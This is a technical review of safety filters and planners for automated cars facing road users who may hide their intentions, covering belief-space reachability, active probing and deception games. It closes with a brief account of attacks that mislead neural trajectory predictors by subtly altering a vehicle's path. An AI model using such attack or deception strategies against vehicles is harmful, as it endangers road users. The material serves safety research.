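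*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the safety check itself. The system infers how closely a driver follows a model in which each side responds to the other, and uses this estimate to narrow the set of actions that the check guards against. On real traffic data, it was less conservative than traditional safety methods. Hu and colleagues note that it lacks a recursive guarantee, one that holds at every later step.

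Early versions were slow and handled at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) replaced the full calculation with many simulated walkers. Each walker gets a goal and a value of β drawn from the robot's current belief, and a graphics processor moves them all forward at once. This method runs about 300 times faster than equivalent methods do on an ordinary processor and produces 125 forecasts a second. They tested it on a real robot moving among several people.

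Confidence-aware prediction protects the car when a person's behavior matches none of its models, but not when the person imitates a type of road user it does model. A Segway rider who stands still fits the pedestrian model, so the car's confidence in that model stays high and it predicts only a narrow range of movements.

### Making the other driver show their intention

A car can also act to reduce its uncertainty. In active probing, it makes a small move, such as edging towards the next lane, and watches how the other driver responds. A recent example is *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), by Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu.

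Their belief model has an upper level of broad intents, such as aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and a lower level of modes, which are different ways of carrying out each intent. For example, a driver who intends to yield may slow gradually or brake suddenly. A bell curve describes the typical motion in each mode. After each observation, the car scores every mode by how well it explains what the other driver did. An intent's score is the average of its modes' scores, weighted by their current probabilities. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities at both levels.

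The car chooses its action using two goals and a limit:

- **Learning:** it prefers actions that should lower the entropy of its belief after the next observation. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would do the opposite, which looks like a slip.)
- **Influence:** it steers its own motion towards target patterns that Chakravarty and colleagues chose in advance as safe and cooperative.
- **Risk:** it simulates 100 futures for each mode and requires the average cost of the worst five to stay below a set level. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk.

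The car works out an action for each mode and combines them, giving more weight to the more probable modes.

Chakravarty and colleagues simulated lane merges and an intersection without signals, with 500 runs per planner in each:

| Planner | Merges completed safely | Average time to merge | Crossings completed safely | Average time to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing without a risk limit | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% | 8.02 s |
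| Risk limit without probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% | 5.78 s |
| Probing with several predicted paths | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% | 6.80 s |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% | 4.14 s |

The new planner was faster partly because it drove closer to other cars, leaving an average gap of 7.6 metres in merges, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 metres for the other planners. It still failed in 4% of merges and 6% of crossings. Some failures came in dense, fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe, misread aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed.

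These results depend on simulated drivers that followed a deterministic model and reacted predictably to each probe, so a probe always produced useful evidence. A real driver who recognised the probe could slow down as if to yield and then accelerate.

Probing can also change what the other driver intends. At the simulated intersection, the other driver took the car's small movements as a sign that the car would go first, and gave way. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a planner that uses this effect deliberately. In its model, a driver either goes first or yields, and tends to take the role opposite to the one the car seems to be taking. The planner assumes that the driver keeps the same role for the first part of the plan, then may switch in response to the car's actions. In a simulated intersection, the car could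 persuade the driver to yield without compromising safety.

### The belief stays fixed inside the plan

Hu and colleagues object that existing safety methods take account of how positions and speeds will change but treat the car's information as constant. The planners above handle the belief in different ways, all of them simplified:

| Method | The car's belief within one plan |
| --- | --- |
| Most probable type | Certain from the start |
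| Probability threshold | Fixed, with unlikely types left out |
| Contingency games | Fixed until the branching time, then certain |
| Confidence-aware prediction | Fixed throughout |
| Active probing (Chakravarty and colleagues) | Looks one observation ahead |

None of these plans covers the case in which the car classifies someone as a pedestrian with high confidence, then detects several steps later that they are on a Segway. An opponent who can cause such a reversal can therefore put the car in a situation it has no plan for.

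Contingency games have a related weakness, because they estimate the branching time by assuming that people will move as their type predicts. In the crossing scene, the planner predicts that it will be nearly certain of the person's type after two observations. But a person who moves at -2 m/s keeps the belief at 0.5, so each new plan again puts certainty two observations away, and the planner never reaches it. Meanwhile, the car may drive into a position from which no shared segment is safe against both types.

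Constant replanning does not by itself make these methods safe. A car travelling at 10 m/s that makes 125 forecasts a second moves only 8 centimetres between them, but, as in the earlier braking example, it cannot stop for a person 8 metres ahead. If its belief about the person's intention changes only at that distance, even an instant new plan comes too late, unless an earlier plan had already slowed the car in case that belief was wrong.

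Peters and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and defend it on the grounds that games that model exactly how each action changes the belief are generally too hard to solve. They offer theirs as a workable compromise.

### Measuring how fast the car can learn

In 2021, Bajcsy and colleagues took a step towards an answer by treating the car's learning rule as a system that the other person controls. The system's state consists of the person's position and the car's current belief, and the person's movements change both. Engineers can then calculate what the car could come to believe, and how soon, with the same methods they use to calculate where a vehicle could go.

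The calculation gives the shortest time in which the car could learn the simulated person's intention if the person tries to help, and the longest if they try to hinder. The longest time may be infinite, for example when somebody in the crossing scene keeps moving at -2 m/s. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore allowed only actions that were reasonably likely given the person's true goal, so that the person eventually had to reveal it.

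They used the longest time to choose when a contingency plan should branch. In their simulation, an automated car turned left at an intersection while an oncoming car either turned or went straight. The calculation gave the longest time the automated car could need to become 90% confident of either manoeuvre, and the plan branched at the later of the two. They compared this with guarding against both manoeuvres throughout and with a rule-of-thumb branching time of 0.33 seconds:

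| Branching time | Starting belief | Distance left to the car's goal | Closest distance between cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | -0.76 m |
| 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | -1.55 m |
| Longest learning time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Longest learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative distance means that the cars collided. With the longest learning time, the cars stayed apart on average, and the automated car still got closer to its goal than it did without branching. The distances varied widely between runs, so a positive average does not rule out collisions. The oncoming drivers were heading for ordinary goals, so the test did not measure how the plan performs against deception.

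The same method gives the shortest time in which a confidence-aware predictor could detect that its model is wrong. For a person walking in a simulated bookshop, this ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where they started. Detection took longest in cramped corners, where every available step was consistent with heading for the door. The robot cannot react to unexpected behaviour any sooner than this, and a person who hid the change in behaviour would delay the reaction further. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated that a person would confuse an observer for longest by zigzagging.

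The calculation leaves out the car's own motion, so it can show how long a person could keep the car uncertain but not whether the car could still stay safe once it learned the person's intention. The contingency plan also treats 90% confidence as certainty once it branches. Hu and colleagues addressed both gaps in 2023 by combining the car's motion, the person's motion and the car's changing belief in a single safety calculation.

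## Including the vehicle's own beliefs in the safety calculation

Hu and colleagues proposed a filter whose safety value depends on the car's belief as well as on everyone's position and speed. They called the underlying contest the Deception Game, and Hu later named the filter a belief-space safety filter. Unlike a filter with a fixed bound, it relaxes once the person appears to be a pedestrian. But its safety calculation assumes that the person will manipulate the car's belief whenever that helps to cause a crash.

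*From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) explains the motive with the example of an automated car that meets a fallen cyclist. The car might avoid the cyclist 99.9% of the time, but only by always stopping and waiting for them to get out of the way. Hu doubts that this is good enough, and proposes keeping worst-case guarantees under agreed operating conditions while letting the car learn about people as it drives, so that staying safe delays it less.

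### A state that includes the belief

The ordinary Isaacs equation gives a value to each physical situation x. Hu and colleagues replace x with a joint state z = (x, b), where b is the car's belief. If the car is unsure only whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, x has seven coordinates and b has one, the probability that the person is on foot. Their full version has 18 coordinates: the seven physical ones, one probability each for pedestrian and Segway, and nine probabilities for the possible destinations.

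The joint state changes by a rule with two parts:

- next x = f(x, u, d)
- next b = f_L(b, y)

As before, u is the car's action and d is the person's. y is the car's observation of the person, and f_L is the rule the car uses to learn from it, such as Bayes' rule. The person's movement appears in both lines because it changes both where they are and what the car believes about them. Bajcsy and colleagues had already treated the belief update in the second line as something the person could control. With the first line included, the calculation also shows whether the car would still have room to react when its belief changed.

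For the crossing scene, the second line reduces to simple arithmetic. Take the illustrative standard deviation of 2 m/s for both types, and let v be the person's observed speed across the road, negative in the direction a Segway can travel. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

[(v + 4)² − v²] / (2 × 2²) = v + 2.

Each observation therefore adds v + 2 to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "pedestrian" divided by the probability of "Segway". Standing still adds 2, which moves an even belief to odds of about 7.4 to 1, or the probability of 0.88 worked out earlier. A speed of -2 m/s adds nothing, and a speed of -6 m/s subtracts 4.

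### The inferred control bound

The belief enters the safety calculation through a threshold ε, which the designer chooses. The inferred control bound Û(z) contains every action possible for at least one type whose probability is at least ε. The filter leaves out actions that only less probable types could take.

Hu uses a threshold of 0.2 for pedestrian and Segway. The following sequence starts from an even belief:

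| Person's crossing speed | Belief in "pedestrian" | Belief in "Segway" | Speeds the filter guards against next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet observed | 0.5 | 0.5 | -8 to 2 m/s |
| -2 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | -8 to 2 m/s |
| 0 m/s | 0.88 | 0.12 | -2 to 2 m/s |
| -6 m/s | 0.12 | 0.88 | -8 to 0 m/s |

While the person moves at -2 m/s, both ranges stay in the bound and the filter keeps guarding against the Segway. The person gains less from this kind of deception than it might seem, because the filter accounts for the car's uncertainty.

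The next two rows show a more dangerous case. One observation of the person standing still lowers the probability of a Segway to 0.12, so the filter drops that possibility. The person then sets off at -6 m/s, which is outside the bound at that moment. A single observation of the move corrects the car's belief, but only after the move has happened.

The filter can restore a type it has dropped. Suppose the person's first move is at -4 m/s instead, so that "pedestrian" falls to 0.12 and the filter guards only against speeds from -8 to 0 m/s. If the person then stands still, the log-odds return to zero, both types are at 0.5 again, and the filter restores the pedestrian's range. Hu and colleagues call this hypothesis recovery, and contrast it with the contingency planner that permanently discards a type. Because the belief update is part of the rule for the joint state, the safety value reflects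 the possibility that the next observation will restore the pedestrian's range, even while the filter is ignoring that range.

The threshold ε sets how much the filter relies on inference. If ε is zero, every type always meets it. The bound is then always the full list of actions, the belief has no effect on the value, and the filter is the fixed-bound filter of the ordinary Isaacs equation. With two types, the threshold can rise to 0.5, where the filter guards only against the more probable type, or both if they are tied. Above 0.5, an even belief would leave no type in the bound. For nine destinations, the limit is one-ninth, or about 0.11, and Hu and colleagues use 0.05.

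They suggest choosing the threshold either by testing the inference on a large dataset or by having the supplier of the prediction software guarantee a level of reliability in a contract. A dataset of ordinary traffic would show how often ordinary people step outside the inferred bound, but it would be little help in predicting how often someone would do so deliberately.

### The inference hypothesis

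The safety calculation now depends on the person's next action lying inside the inferred bound. Hu and colleagues call this assumption the inference hypothesis. At each step, the vehicle must already assign a probability of ε or more to at least one type that could take the person's next action.

The hypothesis can hold even when the car is wrong about a road user's type. For example, a Segway rider whom the car mistakes for a pedestrian satisfies it as long as they move no faster than 2 m/s, because a pedestrian could do the same. The hypothesis fails only when a road user does something impossible for every type the car has not ruled out.

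The restriction is based on the idea that dangerous actions usually come with some warning. Hu and colleagues give the example of a car that starts out nearly certain that people do not cross highways. They argue that by the time somebody starts to cross, the car must have seen enough to suspect it. They call the restriction "not causal, but inferential", since the car's belief does not prevent a person from acting.

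### The guarantee and why it holds

The safety value over the joint state solves an Isaacs equation of nearly the same form as before. Hu writes it as

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d in Û(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) ] }

where F is the two-part rule for the joint state. The margin g still depends only on the physical situation, since a wrong belief is not itself a crash. The belief matters in two places. It decides which actions the person may take now, through Û(z), and it is part of the next state, so it also decides which actions they may take later.

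Hu and colleagues prove that the car can avoid failure indefinitely if it starts from a joint state with a value of zero or more and the inference hypothesis holds at every step. The proof uses the same argument as for the ordinary Isaacs equation, with the belief added to the state.

If V(z) is zero or more, the car has an action that keeps the next value at zero or more for every move in the inferred bound. By the inference hypothesis, the person's move is in that bound. The car updates its belief with the same rule used in the calculation, so the next joint state also has a value of zero or more, and the same argument applies from there.

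The proof covers a deceptive person without any special treatment because the minimum in the equation runs over every sequence of moves the bound allows, including those designed to mislead the car, and accounts for their effects on the belief. However, the car needs the exact V, and the belief update in the calculation must match the one it runs on the road.

With exact values, the belief-space filter is also at least as permissive as a fixed-bound filter in every situation. This is because every action in the inferred bound is also in the full list, and removing some of the opponent's options cannot make the worst case worse.

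The largest gain comes from ruling out combinations of movements that no single person in the scene could make. A fixed bound of -8 to 2 m/s allows the imagined opponent to walk up the road at 2 m/s, which only a pedestrian can do, and then rush back at 8 m/s, which only a Segway rider can do. In the belief-space calculation, one observation at 2 m/s adds 4 to the log-odds that the person is a pedestrian. Starting from equal probabilities, this lowers the Segway's probability to 0.02 and removes the rush back from the bound. A car that has observed someone walking up the road can therefore pass below them, where a fixed-bound filter would still allow for the impossible reversal.

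### Each side acts for two purposes

Because the person's movement changes both their position and the car's belief, the worst-case opponent tries both to get in the car's way and to keep its fastest moves available by staying ambiguous. These aims conflict sharply in the crossing scene.

With a threshold of 0.2, both types stay in the bound only while the log-odds are between -1.39 and 1.39. If the car makes ten observations a second, a person can stay ambiguous for two seconds only by keeping the running total of v + 2 within those limits for all 20 observations. They can vary their speed from moment to moment, but they must average very nearly -2 m/s. This makes their position almost entirely predictable while their type remains uncertain, because after two seconds they will have crossed 4 metres of road, give or take 14 centimetres.

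That precision depends on the model. With a standard deviation of 4 m/s, the margin grows to about 55 centimetres. The update also treats each observation as independent evidence, although a person's speed is usually close to what it was a tenth of a second earlier. A model that accounted for this would learn more slowly and leave the person more freedom.

The car has two purposes as well. The 2023 version of the equation includes a destination, which in the crossing scene is a point 85 metres along the road:

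V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of [ min over d in Û(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) ] } }

Here ℓ(x) is zero or more once the car has arrived. The formula above leaves out the bounded sensor noise and outside disturbances that Hu and colleagues also let act against the car. This version counts waiting forever as a failure because the car never reaches its destination, even though it avoids the failure set. If the car can't get past safely while it is uncertain, its best action may be one that makes the person reveal information that would reduce the uncertainty.

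Hu and colleagues' run in which the person switched between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements seems to show this. After 4.4 seconds, the car's belief was still split between "pedestrian" and "Segway", and it turned left. To stay in its way, the person had to move up the road, which a Segway in this scene cannot do. In the numerical model used here, moving up the road at 1 m/s would raise the belief in "pedestrian" from 0.5 to 0.95. After that movement, the car had to allow for a speed down the road of only 2 m/s rather than 8, so it turned right and passed in front of the person.

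Control engineers call this dual control, meaning that an action both moves the system and gathers information about it. It differs from the active probing of Chakravarty and colleagues, whose planner gets a separate reward for reducing uncertainty. The belief-space equation has no such reward. The car gathers information only when knowing more would raise the safety value, so it has no reason to provoke a person it could drive past. A single run cannot establish that the car turned left to learn something, though, since the same turn might have made sense as ordinary avoidance.

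### Training a deceiver

Hu and colleagues solved the equation on a grid for a simplified crossing scene with five coordinates. A grid is out of the question for 18, so they trained neural networks by adversarial reinforcement learning, based on the ISAACS method. Each step of a simulated encounter runs as follows:

1. The car's network and the opponent's network each read the joint state and choose an action.
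2. The simulator projects the opponent's action onto the inferred control bound, meaning that it replaces an action outside the bound with the nearest one inside.
3. The simulator moves both parties and passes the new observation to the car's own learning software, which returns an updated belief.
4. The critic updates its estimate of the safety value.

The third step treats the learning software as a black box. It does not require an equation for the software, so the same procedure works when a large neural predictor supplies the belief.

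The projection makes the opponent learn to deceive. Suppose the opponent has just stood still, so the car puts 0.12 on "Segway". If the opponent then tries to move at -6 m/s, the simulator moves it at -2 m/s instead, the nearest speed a pedestrian could manage. If it had kept the car undecided, it could have moved at the full 6 m/s. Over many encounters, it learns that it can use its full speed only while the car is undecided, without anyone programming in a particular trick such as keeping the belief close to an even split.

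The critic learns from a discounted form of the Isaacs equation. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train it towards the target

(1 − γ) × margin + γ × min{ margin, estimated value of what follows }

where the margin is the one after the step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the margin is 3, the critic's estimate of what follows is -2 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.3 − 1.8 = -1.5. The discount makes near dangers count for more than distant ones, which steadies the learning. *MAGICS* (2024) interprets it as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends immediately. As γ approaches 1, the target approaches the ordinary worst case, which is -2 in this example.

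Two networks trained against each other can keep changing strategies without improving. The car learns to defeat the opponent's current trick, the opponent switches to another, and the car forgets its defence against the first. Hu warns that training that ignores this interaction can oscillate too much to ever produce a useful policy. ISAACS updates the opponent more often than the car. It also keeps a leaderboard of earlier opponents and reuses them in training, favouring those with higher win rates.

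The result is still an approximation, without the formal guarantee. Hsu and colleagues measured the error on a simulated race car with five coordinates by comparing the learned critic with a grid solution. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. It erred on the side of caution much more often, but the rarer false-safe errors are the ones that cause crashes. Nobody can run the same comparison for the 18-coordinate scene, because there is no exact solution to check against.

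The projection also limits the training data. Because the simulator never lets the opponent leave the bound, the networks are never trained on the step in which someone the car has taken for a pedestrian suddenly moves at 6 m/s.

### What happens when a person breaks the hypothesis

The inference hypothesis limits what the car expects and has no effect on what the person can do. Hu accepts that the hypothesis may be too strong in practice, because the inference can lag behind events and the designer can choose the thresholds or ranges badly.

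Some violations involve no deception. In the crossing scene, someone who jogs up the road at 4 m/s is outside both types' ranges, so the hypothesis fails whatever the car believes. A fixed-bound filter using the same two ranges would also fail.

The more troubling case is the rider who stands still and then sets off, because here the hypothesis fails where a fixed bound would have held. At ten observations a second, a single step at -6 m/s carries the rider 0.6 metres, when the filter had allowed for at most 0.2. A gap of 40 centimetres might not matter much. But a rider who stands still for longer gains more:

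| Time standing still | Belief in "Segway" | Steps outside the bound at -6 m/s | Distance covered | Distance allowed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.12 | 1 | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 second | 2 in a billion | 5 | 3 m | 1 m |

In the second row, the log-odds have reached 20, and each observation at -6 m/s subtracts only 4. The car needs half a second to bring the Segway back into the bound, and at 10 m/s it travels 5 metres in that time.

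Hypothesis recovery doesn't solve this problem. Once the filter has dropped the Segway hypothesis, its calculation includes only speeds between -2 and 2 m/s, and none of these lowers the log-odds, since v + 2 is never negative in that range. The Segway hypothesis can therefore never return within the calculation, and the safety value is exactly what it would be if the person were known to be on foot. The pedestrian hypothesis can return after being dropped, because a Segway rider who slows down stays inside the bound while looking more and more like a pedestrian. Sensor noise or more types could also let the Segway hypothesis return, but this simplified example shows that the equation does not guarantee it.

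Lowering the threshold helps only briefly. The threshold would have to be below 0.12 to keep the Segway in the bound after one still observation, and about 2 in a billion to keep it there after a full second. With a threshold that low, the designer might as well choose zero and accept the fixed bound. A learning rule that gradually discounted old observations, as in confidence-aware prediction, would shorten the lag without abandoning inference.

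If another road user breaks the hypothesis, the guarantee is suspended, but a crash does not necessarily follow. The guarantee applies again if the joint state after the surprise still has a value of zero or more and the hypothesis holds from then on. Hu and colleagues show a run in which this may have happened. A person had been moving down the road for so long that the car had dropped every destination at the top. When the person abruptly turned round, the car's inference restored two of those destinations within moments, and the car slowed, avoided a collision and reached the end of the road. However, this was one favourable run. Over 1,000 trials, freeing the opponent from the hypothesis raised the failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%.

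Every filter depends on assumptions about other people, which is a fair point in defense of this approach. A fixed bound works only if nobody exceeds it, and RSS relies on braking limits that drivers sometimes break. But engineers can base a fixed bound on facts about bodies and machines that they can measure before the car leaves the factory, such as how fast a Segway goes, whereas the inferred bound depends on what the car has concluded in the last few seconds from evidence the other person supplied. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), Hu calls for safety assurances under operating conditions as well established as those of bridges, power plants and elevators. The inference hypothesis falls far short of that standard when the other person has a reason to mislead the car.

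### Treating unexpected measurements as the opponent

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, November 2026) puts the car's uncertainty into the safety calculation in a different way. It addresses robots that can only estimate where things are. The belief state contains an estimate of the unknown quantities and a covariance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is in each direction.

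When a new measurement arrives, the robot compares it with the one it expected. The difference, known as the innovation, then corrects the estimate. Innovations are random, but Paudel and Borquez let an imagined adversary choose them within a limit:

size of each component of the innovation ≤ κ × √(variance of the estimate + variance of the sensor noise)

This form applies when position is measured directly. The factor κ sets how cautious the filter is. In one test, the variances of the estimate and the measurement were both 0.05 and κ was 3, so the adversary could shift each measurement by up to 0.95. False measurements have less effect when the robot is confident in its estimate, because it gives new measurements little weight. When the variance of the estimate was only 0.001, each correction was about a fiftieth of the innovation, the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

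They also enlarge the failure set by κ standard deviations of the estimate in its most uncertain direction. With a variance of 0.05, this adds 0.67 to a collision radius of 0.25. Hu's failure set has no such margin because, in the crossing scene, everyone's position is known and only the person's type is uncertain.

In two dimensions, whenever the safety value is positive, the true position is outside the failure set with a probability of at least 98.9% if κ is 3, or 86.5% if κ is 2. This guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to a whole trip. It also requires the errors to be normally distributed and the robot to have the correct covariance for them.

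Paudel and Borquez tested the filter in a simulated chase with deliberately noisy sensors. An ordinary filter that treated the estimate as the truth let the pursuer collide with the other vehicle in 24% to 30% of runs, depending on the initial uncertainty. The new filter cut this to 0.1% to 2.5%, but it intervened in more than 90% of runs, and the region it treated as unsafe was 14 to 37 times as large.

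In a second test, a simulated car measured its position using a beacon. The noise grew with distance from the beacon, so the car's route affected how accurately it could locate itself. The new filter had no collisions in 2,000 runs and was active in 29% of time steps. A filter with a constant margin, large enough for the greatest uncertainty, also had no collisions but was active in 49%. A smaller constant margin, based on the uncertainty typical near the obstacle, was active as rarely as the new filter and intervened less forcefully, but the car collided in 0.15% of runs.

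Like Hu's filter, this one gives the adversary less freedom when the robot is more certain. It also relies on an assumption that can fail in practice, because it limits the size of innovations and real innovations have no upper limit. But sensor noise does not respond to the filter, so engineers can record it, count how often it exceeds the limit, and expect roughly the same rate on the road. They cannot do this for a person who has noticed what the filter leaves out.

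Paudel and Borquez's limit also never shrinks to zero, because sensor noise always contributes to it. A similar rule in the crossing scene would still allow for some unexpected motion after the car had settled on "pedestrian". A speed of -6 m/s is three standard deviations from the centre of the pedestrian's curve, so with κ at 3 it would stay just inside the bound. The filter would then have to guard against speeds from -6 to 6 m/s, a wider range than the fixed bound's -8 to 2 m/s.

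## How much a road user can gain by hiding its intention

Guarding against deception makes sense only if a road user can gain something by it. In some situations, hiding an intention costs very little.

Suppose a person is heading for one of two points 10 metres apart, and stands 12 metres from the line between them, equally far from both. Walking straight to either point takes 13 metres. If the person instead walks 6 metres up the middle and then turns, the total is 13.8 metres. At 1.5 m/s, the detour adds about half a second, and for the first four seconds nobody can tell which point the person is heading for. On a straight path, the person would by then be 2.3 metres to one side of the middle.

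Hiding which point it is heading for adds little to a road user's trip at first, because the routes to both points start in nearly the same direction. The first metre travelled midway between the routes adds only 8 centimetres, the seventh adds 26, and the twelfth adds 90.

### What the ambiguity is worth

The value of those four seconds depends on what the observer would have done with the information. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which this value can be calculated. An attacker moves towards one of two goals, and a defender doesn't know which. For every metre the attacker travels, the defender must commit one unit of resources to one of the goals and can't move it later. The attacker wants as few units as possible at the true goal.

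In the walking example, a defender who knew the destination would send all 13 units there. If both destinations are equally likely and everyone starts up the middle, half the units sent during that stretch go to the wrong place on average:

| Distance up the middle | Time ambiguous | Delay | Average units at the true destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 0 s | 0 s | 13.0 |
| 3 m | 2 s | 0.2 s | 11.8 |
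| 6 m | 4 s | 0.5 s | 10.8 |
| 9 m | 6 s | 1.2 s | 10.3 |
| 12 m | 8 s | 2.7 s | 11.0 |

The best plan is to turn after about 9 metres, which makes the defender lose about a fifth of the 13 units. Rostobaya and colleagues call this fraction the value of information. Beyond 9 metres, the defender gains more from the longer walk than it loses from the extra ambiguity.

In some places, a road user gains nothing by hiding its intention. On open ground, the same arithmetic gives hiding a value of zero when the directions to the two goals differ by 120 degrees or more, because any step that keeps both goals possible is too long a detour. Rostobaya and colleagues show a map on which the attacker's best strategy from one starting point is to take the direct path. In their simulations on random grids, obstacles lowered the value of information on average but made it vary more from map to map. Staying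 ambiguous also worked better than heading for the wrong goal first.

Another defender in the study assumed that people take efficient routes, and it always chose the more likely goal. On one grid, this defender placed an average of 11 units at the true goal, compared with 11.4 for the best possible strategy. Trusting people's movements therefore lowered the average only slightly there. However, the attacker had planned its route against the better defender, and a route designed to fool this one might have done more damage.

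### Why a deceiver may act at random

Now suppose the defender knows that 60% of people go to the left-hand point. If everyone walks up the middle, the defender sends everything left during that stretch. With such a plan, people can at best leave an average of 11.2 units at the true destination.

They can do better by choosing their route partly at random. People heading right always start up the middle. People heading left do so two times out of three, and otherwise walk straight to their destination. Of every 100 people, 40 on the middle line are heading left and 40 are heading right, so the defender can only guess which way each will go. The other 20 reveal their destination and face all 13 units. The average falls to 10.9.

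This is an example of a general result about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds on work that Pierre Cardaliaguet published in 2007. In these games, one player has a private type, and the other knows only the probabilities of the possible types. Both move continuously and see each other's movements. Cardaliaguet showed that such a game has a definite value and that this value is a convex function of those probabilities, meaning that between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them.

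The walking example shows where the convexity comes from. Without randomising, people leave 10.3 units at the true destination when the defender's belief is 0.5, 11.2 when it is 0.6 and 13 when it is 1. A straight line between the first and last values gives 10.9 at 0.6, which is below 11.2. Randomising splits the belief, which becomes 1 for a fifth of people and 0.5 for the rest, and this lowers the average to 10.9. Where the graph is already convex, splitting the belief would only hurt the informed player, who should reveal nothing.

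When the informed player has two possible types, it never needs to choose between more than two actions at a time. The uninformed player has a harder problem because its best reply depends on the other player's type, which it can't see. Ghimire and colleagues find the uninformed player's strategy by solving a second game with one more dimension. In their simulations, this player moved more conservatively than one who knew the opponent's strategy.

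In this theory, the uninformed player's belief is right on average. When a defender who understands the strategy above assigns a probability of 0.5 to "left", the other player goes left half the time. The deceiver gains by withholding information, never by making the defender confidently wrong.

A real car may not have this protection. In the crossing scene, after a Segway rider stood still for one second, the car was almost certain that the rider was a pedestrian. If the car had expected deceptive riders to copy pedestrians exactly, its belief would have stayed at 0.5. Hu and colleagues' filter takes the car's learning rule into account when it plans, but it doesn't correct the rule to allow for deception.

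### When to stop hiding

A person who never reveals an intention can't act on it. Ghimire and colleagues illustrate this with Hexner's game, a contest from 1979 in which an attacker tries to end up closer than a defender to a target that only the attacker knows. In their version, the attacker moves as if it didn't know the target for the first 40% of the game, then heads straight for it.

They then turned the game into simplified football by adding a rule that the defender must not catch the attacker. With this rule, waiting and then running no longer works, and the attacker sometimes acts at random. They approximated the solution with neural networks and simulated ten games from each starting position to measure how long the attacker kept its target secret. It tended to keep the secret longest when it was equally far from both targets.

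*On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) studies a hidden ability instead of a hidden destination, which is closer to whether somebody is on a Segway. "Linear-quadratic" means that movement depends linearly on each player's position and controls, and costs depend on their squares. This makes the game much easier to solve.

Equilibrium play provably has two phases. During the first, both types move in the same way, so the opponent learns nothing about which type it faces. In the second, each type openly plays its own best strategy. Once the players know when the first phase ends, they can solve each phase with standard equations, so finding the best strategy reduces to choosing that time.

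Milzman and Maity tested this with a simulated chase lasting 10 time units. The evader moves 1.5 times as effectively along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer doesn't know which. The pursuer starts out much stronger, but its effectiveness falls from about 1.0 to 0.2 while the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8, with the change centred on time 5. They tried four versions, from a gradual change to a sharp one. In every version, the evader did best by hiding its better axis for a while and then revealing it. The sharper the change, the closer the best time to reveal it was to time 5, and the more the evader gained from hiding.

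In encounters with cars, the gain from hiding an intention also depends on when the rider sets off. A rider who sets off while the car can still stop gains little from having hidden the intention until then. If the rider waits too long, the car will already have passed.

Milzman and Maity's result assumes that the opponent learns the evader's type with certainty at the first visible difference between the types, as it would if there were no noise. It also assumes that the evader chooses its strategy before learning its own type. After learning it, an evader of one type might do better by abandoning the strategy, a possibility Milzman and Maity leave to future work.

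### Which assumptions fail on a road

In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025) list what both players must know: how everyone moves, what each type wants, the starting probability of each type and the equilibrium itself. Both must also see and remember every movement. Cars and pedestrians meet few of these conditions.

Road users' aims are rarely zero-sum. A pedestrian who bluffs to make a car yield wants to cross the road and would lose far more than the car in a collision. Zero-sum games therefore overstate how far most people would go to deceive a car. This overstatement matters less for a filter, which plans for the worst case anyway, than for a forecast of how people will behave.

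The car may also have the wrong list of road-user types, and nobody can give it reliable starting probabilities for people who intend to mislead it. These errors help the deceiver because they make the car misread the evidence.

The assumption of perfect rationality errs in the other direction, because few people could work out on the pavement that they should walk 9.1 metres and then turn, or go straight exactly one time in three. They could still get most of the gain by turning at 6 metres, as the table above shows. Software that controls a vehicle could come closer to the best strategy.

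Success also means something different in the games than it does for a safety filter. Losing a fifth of the units on average may be tolerable for a defender, but a filter has to prevent failure in every encounter its guarantee covers. Ghimire and colleagues' football game includes a hard limit, but it applies to the attacker, who has the hidden information and must avoid being caught. On a road, the car has to avoid the collision without knowing the other road user's intention, so their theorem doesn't transfer directly.

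### Misleading software that predicts movement

Many automated cars use neural networks to predict another vehicle's path over the next few seconds from a few seconds of its past positions. Researchers have tested whether plausible driving can mislead these networks. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) classifies such attacks as white-box if the attacker has full access to the model and black-box otherwise.

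Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three prediction models on three sets of recorded traffic, with 100 scenes from each. They shifted one vehicle's recorded positions by at most a metre, so that it would normally stay in its lane. The average forecast error rose by 167%, and the error at the last predicted moment by 150%. In 62% of cases, the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width, enough that the automated vehicle might well respond differently.

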